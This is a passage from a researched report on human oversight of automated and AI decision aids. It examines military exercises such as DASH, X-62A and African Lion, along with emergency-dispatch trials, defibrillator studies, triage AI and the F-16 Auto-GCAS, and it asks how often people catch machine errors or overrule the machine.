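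About half of the recommendations were wrong. In the two missions where the advice was good or started well, participants rated their trust at 3.82 out of 5 on average. In the two where it was bad or started badly, they rated it at 2.37, followed a smaller share of the recommendations and identified fewer signals correctly. Since each signal was either a target or a decoy, anyone who rejected a wrong recommendation got the right answer. Participants apparently caught some errors and missed others.

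This is the most direct evidence from these trials on whether people catch a machine's mistakes, but it probably overstates how well they do. Participants learned from the messages within minutes that the machine was unreliable, whereas a pilot in combat who destroys a decoy may never find out.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the machine's early accuracy set people's trust, which then changed little when the machine got better or worse. That would be worrying for a crew whose equipment works well at first and fails later. However, the machine's accuracy changed after the third of five signals, which left little time for trust to adjust. The paper's table of missions also contradicts its text about which recommendations were wrong.

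Participants rated their trust on the tablet as the mission went on, but these ratings had no significant correlation with how often they followed the machine. Their answers to a longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with compliance, at 0.48, though this accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

### Trust in real aircraft

Real flight carries a risk of crashing that simulators do not, and where pilots keep their hands during it may reveal more than a rating. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a two-seat light airplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could switch the automation off, and on uncrewed flights a pilot on the ground could take control. Several team members worked for Ribbit, the company developing the system,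 and others for Canada's defense research agency and air force.

Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own flights and rated, from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it on. Wang and colleagues used a model in which a pilot takes over when leaving the system on requires more trust than the pilot has.

Pilots needed little trust in the automation while taxiing, more during takeoff and most at landing. During takeoff the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the automation, and a sudden dip of the nose just after lift-off caused stress and distrust even when the dip was safe. In cruise the automation held its course more precisely than the pilots could, and their trust slowly grew.

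Pilots sometimes chose manual control for reasons that had little to do with the automation's reliability. Some taxied manually because the automation accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. Some tests required rocking the aircraft back and forth to measure its stability, and pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they were at the controls themselves, although they knew that the automation had finer control. This looks like a mild form of algorithm aversion.

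The trust ratings are weak evidence of why pilots take over. Participants worked them out afterwards from the recordings and flight data, partly from when they had disengaged the automation, so it is to be expected that low trust coincides with disengagement. A count of takeovers, with the reason for each, would have been more useful, but Wang and colleagues do not publish one.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) took measurements during flight as nine pilots managed a mission from the cockpit while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded when the pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze between checking it and other work, and how hard they were working. The researchers acknowledged that they still had to find out whether a given level of trust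 was too high, too low or appropriate. A pilot who keeps glancing at the agent may distrust it or may be supervising it properly.

This research continued under Air Combat Evolution, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA (2023) described flights in L-29 jet trainers to measure how much test pilots trusted an AI to dogfight while they handled the wider battle. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment, partly funded by the program, in which pilots used an aid that helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the aid, the pilots performed better, had a lower workload and reported more trust, which is a benefit only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. The combat maneuvers were real, but the autonomous agents were simulated.

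In the program's best-known flights, an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed aircraft. Safety pilots on board could each disengage the AI, but according to Edwards Air Force Base they never had to during the dogfights. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights.

The safety pilots did not need to take over from the AI in any of the 21 flights. This is some evidence that the AI was reliable, but it is limited. If each flight had a 13% chance of needing a takeover, 21 flights in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The flights provide no evidence on whether a safety pilot could recognize a dangerous maneuver and disengage the AI in time, because none had to.

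The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that at least one pilot in an earlier series of DARPA tests switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced that it would endanger him. There is no record of whether he was right.

### Faster plans in Las Vegas

Most publicity about recent exercises concerns speed. In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers from industry and the military spend two weeks building software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The software only recommends actions, which places it at level 4 or below on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, and no weapons are fired. In these experiments, control means being able to spot and reject a bad recommendation.

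US and Canadian personnel took part in the first experiment. A colonel quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) said machine support could make decisions faster and better. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary, people dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many solutions, with no loss of quality.

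In DASH 2 that summer, the software matched weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams without it, and was about as accurate as people. For one tool, 70% of recommendations were valid, and according to the article, a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

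Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, gave The War Zone a more guarded account. He recalled that the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds and the operators produced three in 16 minutes, a much smaller ratio than 30 to one. He added that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software could pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a person would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

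The volume of output makes checking difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One person spending 12 seconds on each solution would need 20 hours to review 6,000. In practice, software would have to rank them, and the crew would see only the top few. The ranking would then matter as much as the crew's judgment, because the crew could not choose a good plan it was never shown.

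### Best machine against typical person

In DASH 3, in September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked out whole courses of action, such as how to move aircraft from a damaged base or protect a drifting ship. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software took under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best machine's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's.

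The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the best of several tools raises the score even when all of them are equally good. If seven tools (the number of teams in DASH 3) each produced 20 plans, and every plan had a 70% chance of being valid, the luckiest tool would score about 83% on average. The best of several human teams would benefit in the same way, but the public accounts don't report the best team's score. Luck of this size could not explain a gap of 49 points, but it makes 97% a poor guide to what a crew would get from an ordinary tool, or even from the same tool next time.

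In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team in charge, says the people and machines also prepared differently. Both received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool reformatted all the data and translated the text so that its software could use them, while the people had to remember the material and often could not.

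Ohlund's team deliberately gave the participants problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work without their usual classified networks and data. The score of 48% therefore does not mean that half of a trained crew's plans for a familiar airstrike would fail. But a real war would also produce unfamiliar problems, so the test was not unreasonable.

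A fairer trial would compare the average tool with the average team, or the best with the best. A commander deciding whether to adopt the software would learn more from comparing people working alone with people using it, including the time they spend checking its output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. The published time of "under a minute" covers only the software's share of the work. If finishing such a plan took ten minutes, to take a made-up figure, the total time would fall from 19 minutes to about 11. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

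In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of these steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

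Linking tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. An operator who sees only the final plan may have trouble telling which step went wrong.

The MASH organizers asked operators to look for faults. Henley describes the operators as evaluators who stress-tested the software's logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. They must have caught some wrong outputs, and a record of how many they caught and missed would be valuable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. For a later DASH event, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload but no results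 on errors.

### Three minutes in Morocco

African Lion 2026, a multinational exercise that ended in May, brought similar software closer to live weapons. Staff at an operations center in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, used Palantir's Maven system to sort battlefield data and help choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said his colleagues made one decision in three minutes that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike, so this was management by consent at most.

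These figures imply that the decision was 40 to 60 times faster, but the two or three hours are one officer's estimate of the past, and nobody appears to have timed a staff doing the same task without the software. It is also unclear which steps became shorter. If the software only sped up the collating of reports, the person approving the strike might have had as long to think as before, but if that person also spent less time deliberating, the check on the machine was weaker. Three minutes in total leaves little time to telephone another unit about a doubtful target.

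*Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (DVIDS, 2026), an official closing statement, also says the exercise shortened the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), but gives no timings.

Soldiers remotely controlled the machine gun on one self-driving vehicle, whose maker told CBS News that it could automate the firing too. Leonguerrero said that systems able to fire without a human in the loop already exist. One officer at the exercise, who asked not to be named, told CBS News of never being comfortable with handing over the decision to fire. Senior officers in Lushenko's survey expressed similar reluctance. The exercise did not test this reluctance, because the officer never worked with a weapon that fired by itself.

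### What public accounts leave out

Accounts of these events seldom include how often people caught a wrong output or stopped the machine:

| Event | Control people had | Reported evidence of catching errors or stopping the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson | Could do tasks by hand | None |
| CaTE | Varied by event | None by 2025 |
| Lyons's wingman study | Could report a fault and choose another aircraft | A 20-second limit for reporting faults, but no success rate |
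| Scielzo and Lin | Could reject recommendations and check sensor data | Compliance and accuracy when recommendations were wrong |
| Optionally piloted aircraft | Could disengage the automation | Examples of takeovers, but no count |
| Highland and colleagues | Could disengage the automation | Disengagement, used as a sign of trust |
| X-62A dogfights | Could disengage the AI | No takeovers needed |
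| DASH and MASH | Could reject or change plans | None; evaluators scored the plans |
| African Lion 2026 | Could refuse to approve the strike | None |

Secrecy and commercial interests explain some of the gaps in the published evidence. Officials withheld the X-62A's win-loss ratio against the crewed aircraft on national security grounds, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. For commercial reasons, Wang and colleagues could disclose only certain details of a proprietary system, and the Air Force did not name the companies in DASH 3, so outsiders cannot track how a particular tool performs across events.

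Organizers and companies also have reasons to prefer good results. Ohlund's team runs DASH and announces its results. More than a dozen companies at African Lion were competing for contracts. Air Combat Evolution set out to increase people's trust in autonomy, so a finding that pilots should trust it less would have been awkward. This doesn't make the figures false, and some of the most useful cautions came from Ohlund and Claude. But they gave them to journalists, and the DVIDS article on DASH 3 doesn't mention that the best tool was specially prepared.

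The published results of DASH 3 are hard to interpret because the accounts do not give the number of plans behind the 97% or the scores of the other tools. They also do not make clear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines, which could have influenced their judgment in either direction. The speed figures are slightly inconsistent. Going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95% of the time, but Ohlund spoke of "up to 90%".

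To measure human control, organizers would have to know which outputs are wrong and record what people do with each one. They would have to count the good outputs people reject as well as the bad ones they catch, because a crew could catch every error by rejecting everything. As in laboratory experiments, a reliable tool would make too few errors to study, so the practical solution is to plant some. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully model the weather, and staff entered events such as airfield closures by hand. Organizers could plant faulty recommendations the same way.

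## Emergency-response drills

Researchers who stage emergency drills often introduce the kind of fault that military exercises leave out. They have sent people into smoke with a robot guide that had just lost its way, and asked a bystander to hold a patient's arm as a defibrillator was about to deliver a shock. Most people in this research could ignore or overrule the machine. The exceptions were rescuers whose defibrillator controlled the timing of the shock, and seven health workers who watched software assign hospital beds and could not stop it.

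### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a fire after seeing it perform badly. The robot, steered throughout by a hidden researcher, led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them it went straight there, and for the rest it first entered the wrong room and drove in circles. While each volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot pointing toward an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left through the marked door they had come in by.

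Only 13 of them had seen the robot get lost. If 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing that, all 13 would follow it about one time in 18, so the true share could be well below 100%, though it is probably still high.

The same laboratory got a different result when Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had people find their way out of a virtual maze. Trust in the robot fell by about half after it had guided them badly, and people who trusted it less tended not to use it again. Smoke and an alarm may leave people too hurried to consider a robot's record. The volunteers in the building may also have reasonably thought that a robot that was bad at finding meeting rooms could still find the exits. To go back, they would also have had to walk through the smoky corridor.

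The team tried other ways of making the robot look unreliable. Only errors during the emergency deterred people, according to Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, and even then some followed the robot toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The article also reports the team's doubts about its result. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The younger students among them may also have been unusually trusting of technology.

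The US Air Force's basic research office helped fund the work, according to GTRI, Georgia Tech's applied research institute. Some of the doubts matter less for troops than for the public in a fire, because soldiers may well follow a machine when they think the person in charge expects it. Better calibrated trust would not change that. A more important difference is that the volunteers had known the robot for only a few minutes, while a crew trains with its equipment for months. The drone experiment that Wagner later worked on found similar deference among more than 500 people, but they were also new to their robot and in no more danger than the earlier volunteers.

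### Alerts that dispatchers could ignore

People who answer emergency calls have no reason to doubt that the danger is real. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed live calls in Copenhagen and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, the protocol was to send an ambulance and a physician immediately.

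The 16-month trial included 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alert hardly changed their speed either. Dispatchers took an average of 20 seconds to recognize the arrest after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

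Across all 169,049 calls that the software processed, it found more of the arrests than dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognized | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Because only 1,110 of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, most alerts were false, as is usual with alarms for a rare danger. About 4,400 were false and about 940 were correct, so dispatchers who doubted an alert would be right about four times out of five.

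Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and regret not giving them more training. But dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests being studied, so even full compliance could not have produced the ten-point improvement the team had planned the trial around. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and these were apparently easier for people to recognize too.

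If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A health service might accept this, since total dispatches would have risen by only 2.7%. An air defense crew could not accept 28 false responses for each additional missile it caught, because each false response could kill a friendly pilot. The dispatchers could also check an alert by listening to the caller and asking questions, whereas a crew that sees only the word "missile" has no other evidence.

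*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the Copenhagen software did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not tell a well-founded alert from a poor one. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a planned Canadian study that will show call-takers both the likelihood of cardiac arrest and the reasons for the estimate. The study will also examine whether call-takers trust and use the software.

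Software had slightly more influence in Sweden, where dispatchers could request a risk assessment. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the screen then showed which patient the model rated at greatest risk, along with the model's confidence. After consulting the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher decided which patient would get the ambulance.

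Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software's help and 62.5% without it, counting ties as correct. Vital signs that the crews measured later determined which patient was sickest. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the team stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500 because one member needed the study for a doctoral thesis. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research published from 2021 to August 2026, found only two randomized trials, which together showed no consistent improvement.

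In the Swedish design, one of the waiting patients had to go first, so the software could not send an ambulance to someone who did not need one. This advantage would carry over to some military decisions, such as when a battery's crew chooses which of several confirmed missiles to engage first. The design would not help a crew decide whether an object is a missile at all.

### Defibrillators that choose the moment

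Automated defibrillators provide the closest evidence from drills on machines that act without their user's consent. A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyzes the heart's rhythm. If a shock might restore a normal rhythm, the device charges and warns everyone to stand clear. A semi-automatic model then waits for the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one delivers the shock by itself.

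The semi-automatic model is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The fully automatic one is roughly at level 6, because a rescuer could still prevent the shock by switching the device off or pulling away a pad. Neither model requires the rescuer to judge the heart rhythm. The rescuer's main job before the shock is to make sure nobody is touching the patient, because the current could injure anyone who is. Some people feared that rescuers who did not control the timing of the shock would fail to do this.

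Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues (2005), in *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation*, compared how untrained nursing students used the two types of defibrillator. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, tested safety. They randomly assigned 176 members of the public to one of the two types and asked them to treat a manikin while a bystander touched its upper arm. Videos showed who was touching the manikin when the device delivered the shock. The analysis covered 150 people after exclusions for technical problems and breaches of the protocol.

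| At the moment of the shock | Fully automatic (68 people) | Semi-automatic (82 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander was clear | 37% | 23% |
| Both rescuer and bystander were clear | 34% | 18% |

The rescuers themselves were clear in 65% of cases, with no difference between the devices. They protected themselves much more often than they protected the bystander.

Rescuers did no worse when the machine set the timing. In 82% of cases, rescuers with a button pressed it while someone was touching the manikin, so having to give consent did not make most of them check. The Boeing 757 pilots who approved faulty actions in the simulator had a similar problem, although they were experts and the rescuers were untrained.

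Hosmans and colleagues suggest two reasons why people did better with the fully automatic device. It gave additional instructions, and people using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander. The button may have taken up their attention. If the extra instructions made the difference, adding them to the semi-automatic device might have worked as well. The two explanations can't be separated using this trial because the devices differed in both respects.

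The automatic device's advantage is also fragile, because the difference in combined safety would no longer have been statistically significant if two of its 23 safe cases had turned out differently. If the groups began with 88 people each, the analysis lost 20 from the fully automatic group and only six from the other, and the people who broke the protocol may have been the ones who were struggling. The trial is stronger evidence that having a button does not guarantee a check than it is that removing the button makes people safer.

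For a missile crew, the nearest equivalent of the bystander is a friendly aircraft in the area. The trial suggests that designers should not rely on a firing key to make crews check for friendly aircraft, and that a specific spoken instruction at the right moment might help. However, a rescuer can see someone touching the patient and tell them to move, while a missile crew may have no quick way to find or warn an aircraft. The trial also did not include a wrong diagnosis, so it provides no evidence on whether people would stop an unnecessary shock.

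Professionals may react differently from laypeople to a defibrillator without a shock button, since they are used to controlling the shock. *Fully automatic external defibrillators in acute care* (2006), a study of clinicians' experiences, called for a better understanding of how these devices may challenge established practice. Soldiers who once fired a weapon by hand could have similar difficulties when it becomes automatic.

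### Delegating triage

Triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first, often has no right answer, unlike the narrow decision a defibrillator makes. Two experienced medics may disagree about whether to first treat the more badly injured soldier or the one more likely to survive. DARPA's In the Moment program investigates whether medics would delegate such decisions to AI with the same priorities as theirs.

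In 2022, DARPA planned for the program to last three and a half years, covering triage first for small units and then for mass casualties. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a program statement describing algorithms that could make "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which no person would approve or supervise. Kitware, one of the companies building the algorithms, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that such decisions have been the focus since April 2025.

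The researchers first use dilemmas to score medics on priorities such as how much they favor casualties from their own unit and how much they consider a patient's blame for what happened. The researchers then set the AI to decide as a person with particular scores would, and show the medics its decisions.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 US military medical personnel. The researchers recruited mostly combat medics. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 or 0.23, depending on whether the researchers matched one priority or several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Given a choice between an AI aligned with them and a standard version, participants chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

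The 85% is the share of medics who preferred one machine over the other when they had to pick one. It doesn't measure willingness to delegate, because even a medic who would let neither machine decide had to choose between them. To measure that, the choices would have to include medics keeping the decision themselves.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, using DARPA's methods and equipment. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual-reality mass-casualty scenes. They used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough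 to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results. Dstl says the findings will inform further research on teams of people and AI, and that more confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups faster.

Concealing the AI follows the program's original design. Matt Turek, then its manager, explained in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* that the judges would not know whether a decision came from an aligned algorithm, a standard one or a person. Concealment is a good way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because judges cannot mark a decision down merely for coming from a machine. It also means the British trials measured willingness to delegate to an unseen medic. In actual use, troops would know they were handing decisions to AI, and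 many might refuse for that reason alone. The officers in Lushenko's survey, who knew they were rating AI, trusted it less when it was fully autonomous.

Shared priorities also affected trust among people with no medical knowledge. Smith and colleagues showed AI triage decisions to 263 civilians, who had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the AI agreed with them. Explanations seemed to help most when people already agreed with the AI, which suggests that explanations strengthened existing trust more than they created it. Removing explanations had no statistically significant effect overall.

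Trusting a machine because it agrees with you is reasonable when there is no right answer, but risky when there is one. Suppose an operator and a machine each misidentify 10% of aircraft as friendly or hostile. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 18% of aircraft, which gives the operator a reason to check those, and they will both be wrong about only 1%. If the machine makes exactly the same errors as the operator, they will never disagree and will both be wrong about 10%. Designing a machine to decide as its operator would could therefore make a veto less useful for identifying targets, even if it makes the operator more comfortable.

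### Triage with no power to overrule

The medics in these trials said whether they would delegate, but did not have to watch a machine make decisions they disliked. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that put seven health professionals in the Netherlands in that position. In a computer simulation of a pandemic, each participant assigned patients to intensive care, a general ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. They first worked alone, then received advice from software, then divided the patients with it. In the last round the software assigned every patient, and participants could watch and ask for explanations but could not intervene.

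Before sharing the work, participants answered four questions about whether to prioritise patients by age, profession, sex and family situation. The software scored each patient from 1 to 3 for how severe their symptoms were, then added a quarter of a point for each preference the patient fitted and subtracted a quarter for each one they didn't. Patients who scored 2.5 or more got a bed in intensive care if one was free. A moderately ill patient who fitted three of a participant's four preferences would qualify (2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5).

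All seven participants were uncomfortable being unable to overrule the software, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions. Four had little motivation to supervise, which they blamed on the stressful pace and the difficulty of keeping track. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Even without a veto, five still read explanations, some when they disagreed with a decision and others out of curiosity.

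Distrust alone did not explain the discomfort either. Two participants said the software had followed the values they gave it, and three said they understood its reasoning, which increased their trust. One of these participants still disagreed with some decisions. A crew could likewise think well of a weapon and still object to having no control over it, so making it more reliable would not necessarily remove the objection.

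Participants accepted the software most readily in the round where it only gave advice. Many changed their decision when the advice differed from their own view, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. Participants had full control and felt strongly responsible for the patients, but they were wrong about whose judgment they were following. Military crews could make the same mistake if nobody tells them what data a system learned from.

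With seven participants, the study is too small to estimate how common any of these reactions would be. The round without a veto always came last, so tiredness may have added to the discomfort. Combat troops would have a stronger reason to keep watching, because their own lives could depend on what the machine did. They might also have some control beforehand, as when a commander changes a battery's settings before putting it in automatic mode. The design that van der Waa and colleagues tested similarly lets people revise the software's values between rounds, but the participants had only one round without a veto, so they never got to use that control.

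## Field studies of a fighter jet that takes the controls from its pilot

Since 2014, US Air Force pilots have flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which can take the controls from them to avoid hitting the ground. Unlike the health workers in the triage simulation, these pilots can override the automation. But engineers built Auto-GCAS for moments when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or too late to react, and an override is of little use to a pilot in that state. Researchers questioned pilots before and after the system entered service, so the evidence covers ordinary flying as well as tests.

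Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground. It can happen when a fighter pilot blacks out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates on a target for too long. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system of that name, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### From the terrain map to the pull-up

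Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. The software uses the jet's navigation system to find its position on a digital terrain map. It then projects the jet's path and compares it with a profile of the nearby ground built from the map. Just before the last chance to avoid hitting the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

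Two arrowheads, called chevrons, warn the pilot before the system takes over. They appear at the left and right of the transparent display in front of the pilot, move toward each other as the jet nears the point of takeover, and meet when the pull-up begins.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out in an F-16 while flying with an Arizona squadron and survived because the system pulled the jet up. In Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same flight, the pilot regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled up harder.

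### How late a takeover has to be

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and they gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off, according to Niedober and colleagues. Warnings also could not help an unconscious pilot, and a conscious one might misread them or make the wrong maneuver. An unnecessary takeover would be more disruptive than an unnecessary warning, because it could spoil an attack run. The engineers therefore had to find out how late the system must take over for pilots not to see it as interference.

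In 1997 flight tests, pilots flew toward terrain under various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the researchers could check whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The results showed that pilots would accept a takeover if the recovery was aggressive, using much of the jet's ability to maneuver, and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still miss the ground.

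The 1.5 seconds is therefore not the time left before impact. Earlier researchers defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but a rough calculation shows why time works better. A jet that pulls out of a dive at angle γ, at constant speed V and n times the force of gravity, loses (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)] in height before it levels out. The figures below are for a jet flying at 250 meters per second and pulling 5g over flat ground, and they exclude the time it needs to roll level.

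| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | Greatest height for an acceptable takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 65 m | 89 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 188 m | 398 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 325 m | 1,075 m |

A system that always took over at 400 meters would suit the 30-degree dive. In the 10-degree dive it would act more than eight seconds before the last chance to recover, and in the 60-degree dive it would act too late.

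The engineers also had to keep the total allowance for error within the 1.5 seconds. The map, the navigation system and the software's prediction of the recovery are all slightly inaccurate, so the software starts the pull-up early enough to allow for them. If these errors had required a three-second margin, the jet would have been just as safe, but pilots would have objected to the takeovers.

This limit ruled out relying on warnings. Even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come more than 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a warning system that never gives nuisance warnings. Asking for the pilot's approval would have the same problem. The designers deliberately left too little time for a person to react, because a longer window would have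 meant taking over from pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

### An override that needs an alert pilot

Lockheed Martin states that the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots can also switch the system off during operations. A pilot who pulls up before the chevrons meet keeps control.

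An alert pilot can therefore decide whether to have the protection, but an unconscious pilot cannot. A disoriented pilot can still use the override but might use it wrongly. For example, the pilot might cancel the roll that would turn the jet upright because the jet already feels upright, and more time to veto would not help.

Pilots who leave the system on agree in advance to a takeover that may come when they are unable to refuse. Their acceptance is good evidence of how people regard takeovers they have agreed to in this way. It is weaker evidence of how crews respond when a commander orders them to leave a machine in automatic mode, because those crews are awake during the takeover and may never have agreed to it.

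### What test pilots and engineers thought

Development of the system began in the early 1980s. Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to it, according to ASASI's slides, despite its potential to save their lives. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, examines what 15 experimental test pilots thought of the system before it entered service. The researchers surveyed and interviewed the pilots, joined them at meals and conferences, and watched test missions. All 15 had flown with Auto-GCAS, and half had at least two and a half years' experience with it.

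Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS. Most chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of the pilots chose this level, as did 80% of 15 engineers who had worked on the system. No whole number of pilots out of 15 gives 65%, so probably either ten pilots chose level 7 or the percentage leaves out someone who skipped the question. The answers concern a single system that these people knew well, and do not show that they would accept level 7 in other systems.

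Eleven pilots drew their trust on a graph against the system's capability. They typically began by trusting it less than its capability warranted and ended just below the line that marked calibrated trust. The pilots called this remaining doubt healthy skepticism. Because they estimated the system's capability themselves, the graph shows only that they thought their trust was well calibrated, not that it was.

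Lyons and colleagues found that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. In interviews, pilots said that it did not take over sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably, the chevrons let them anticipate a takeover, and the maneuver was the one they had learned in training. The designers had ranked the system's purpose, avoiding the ground, third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the mission.

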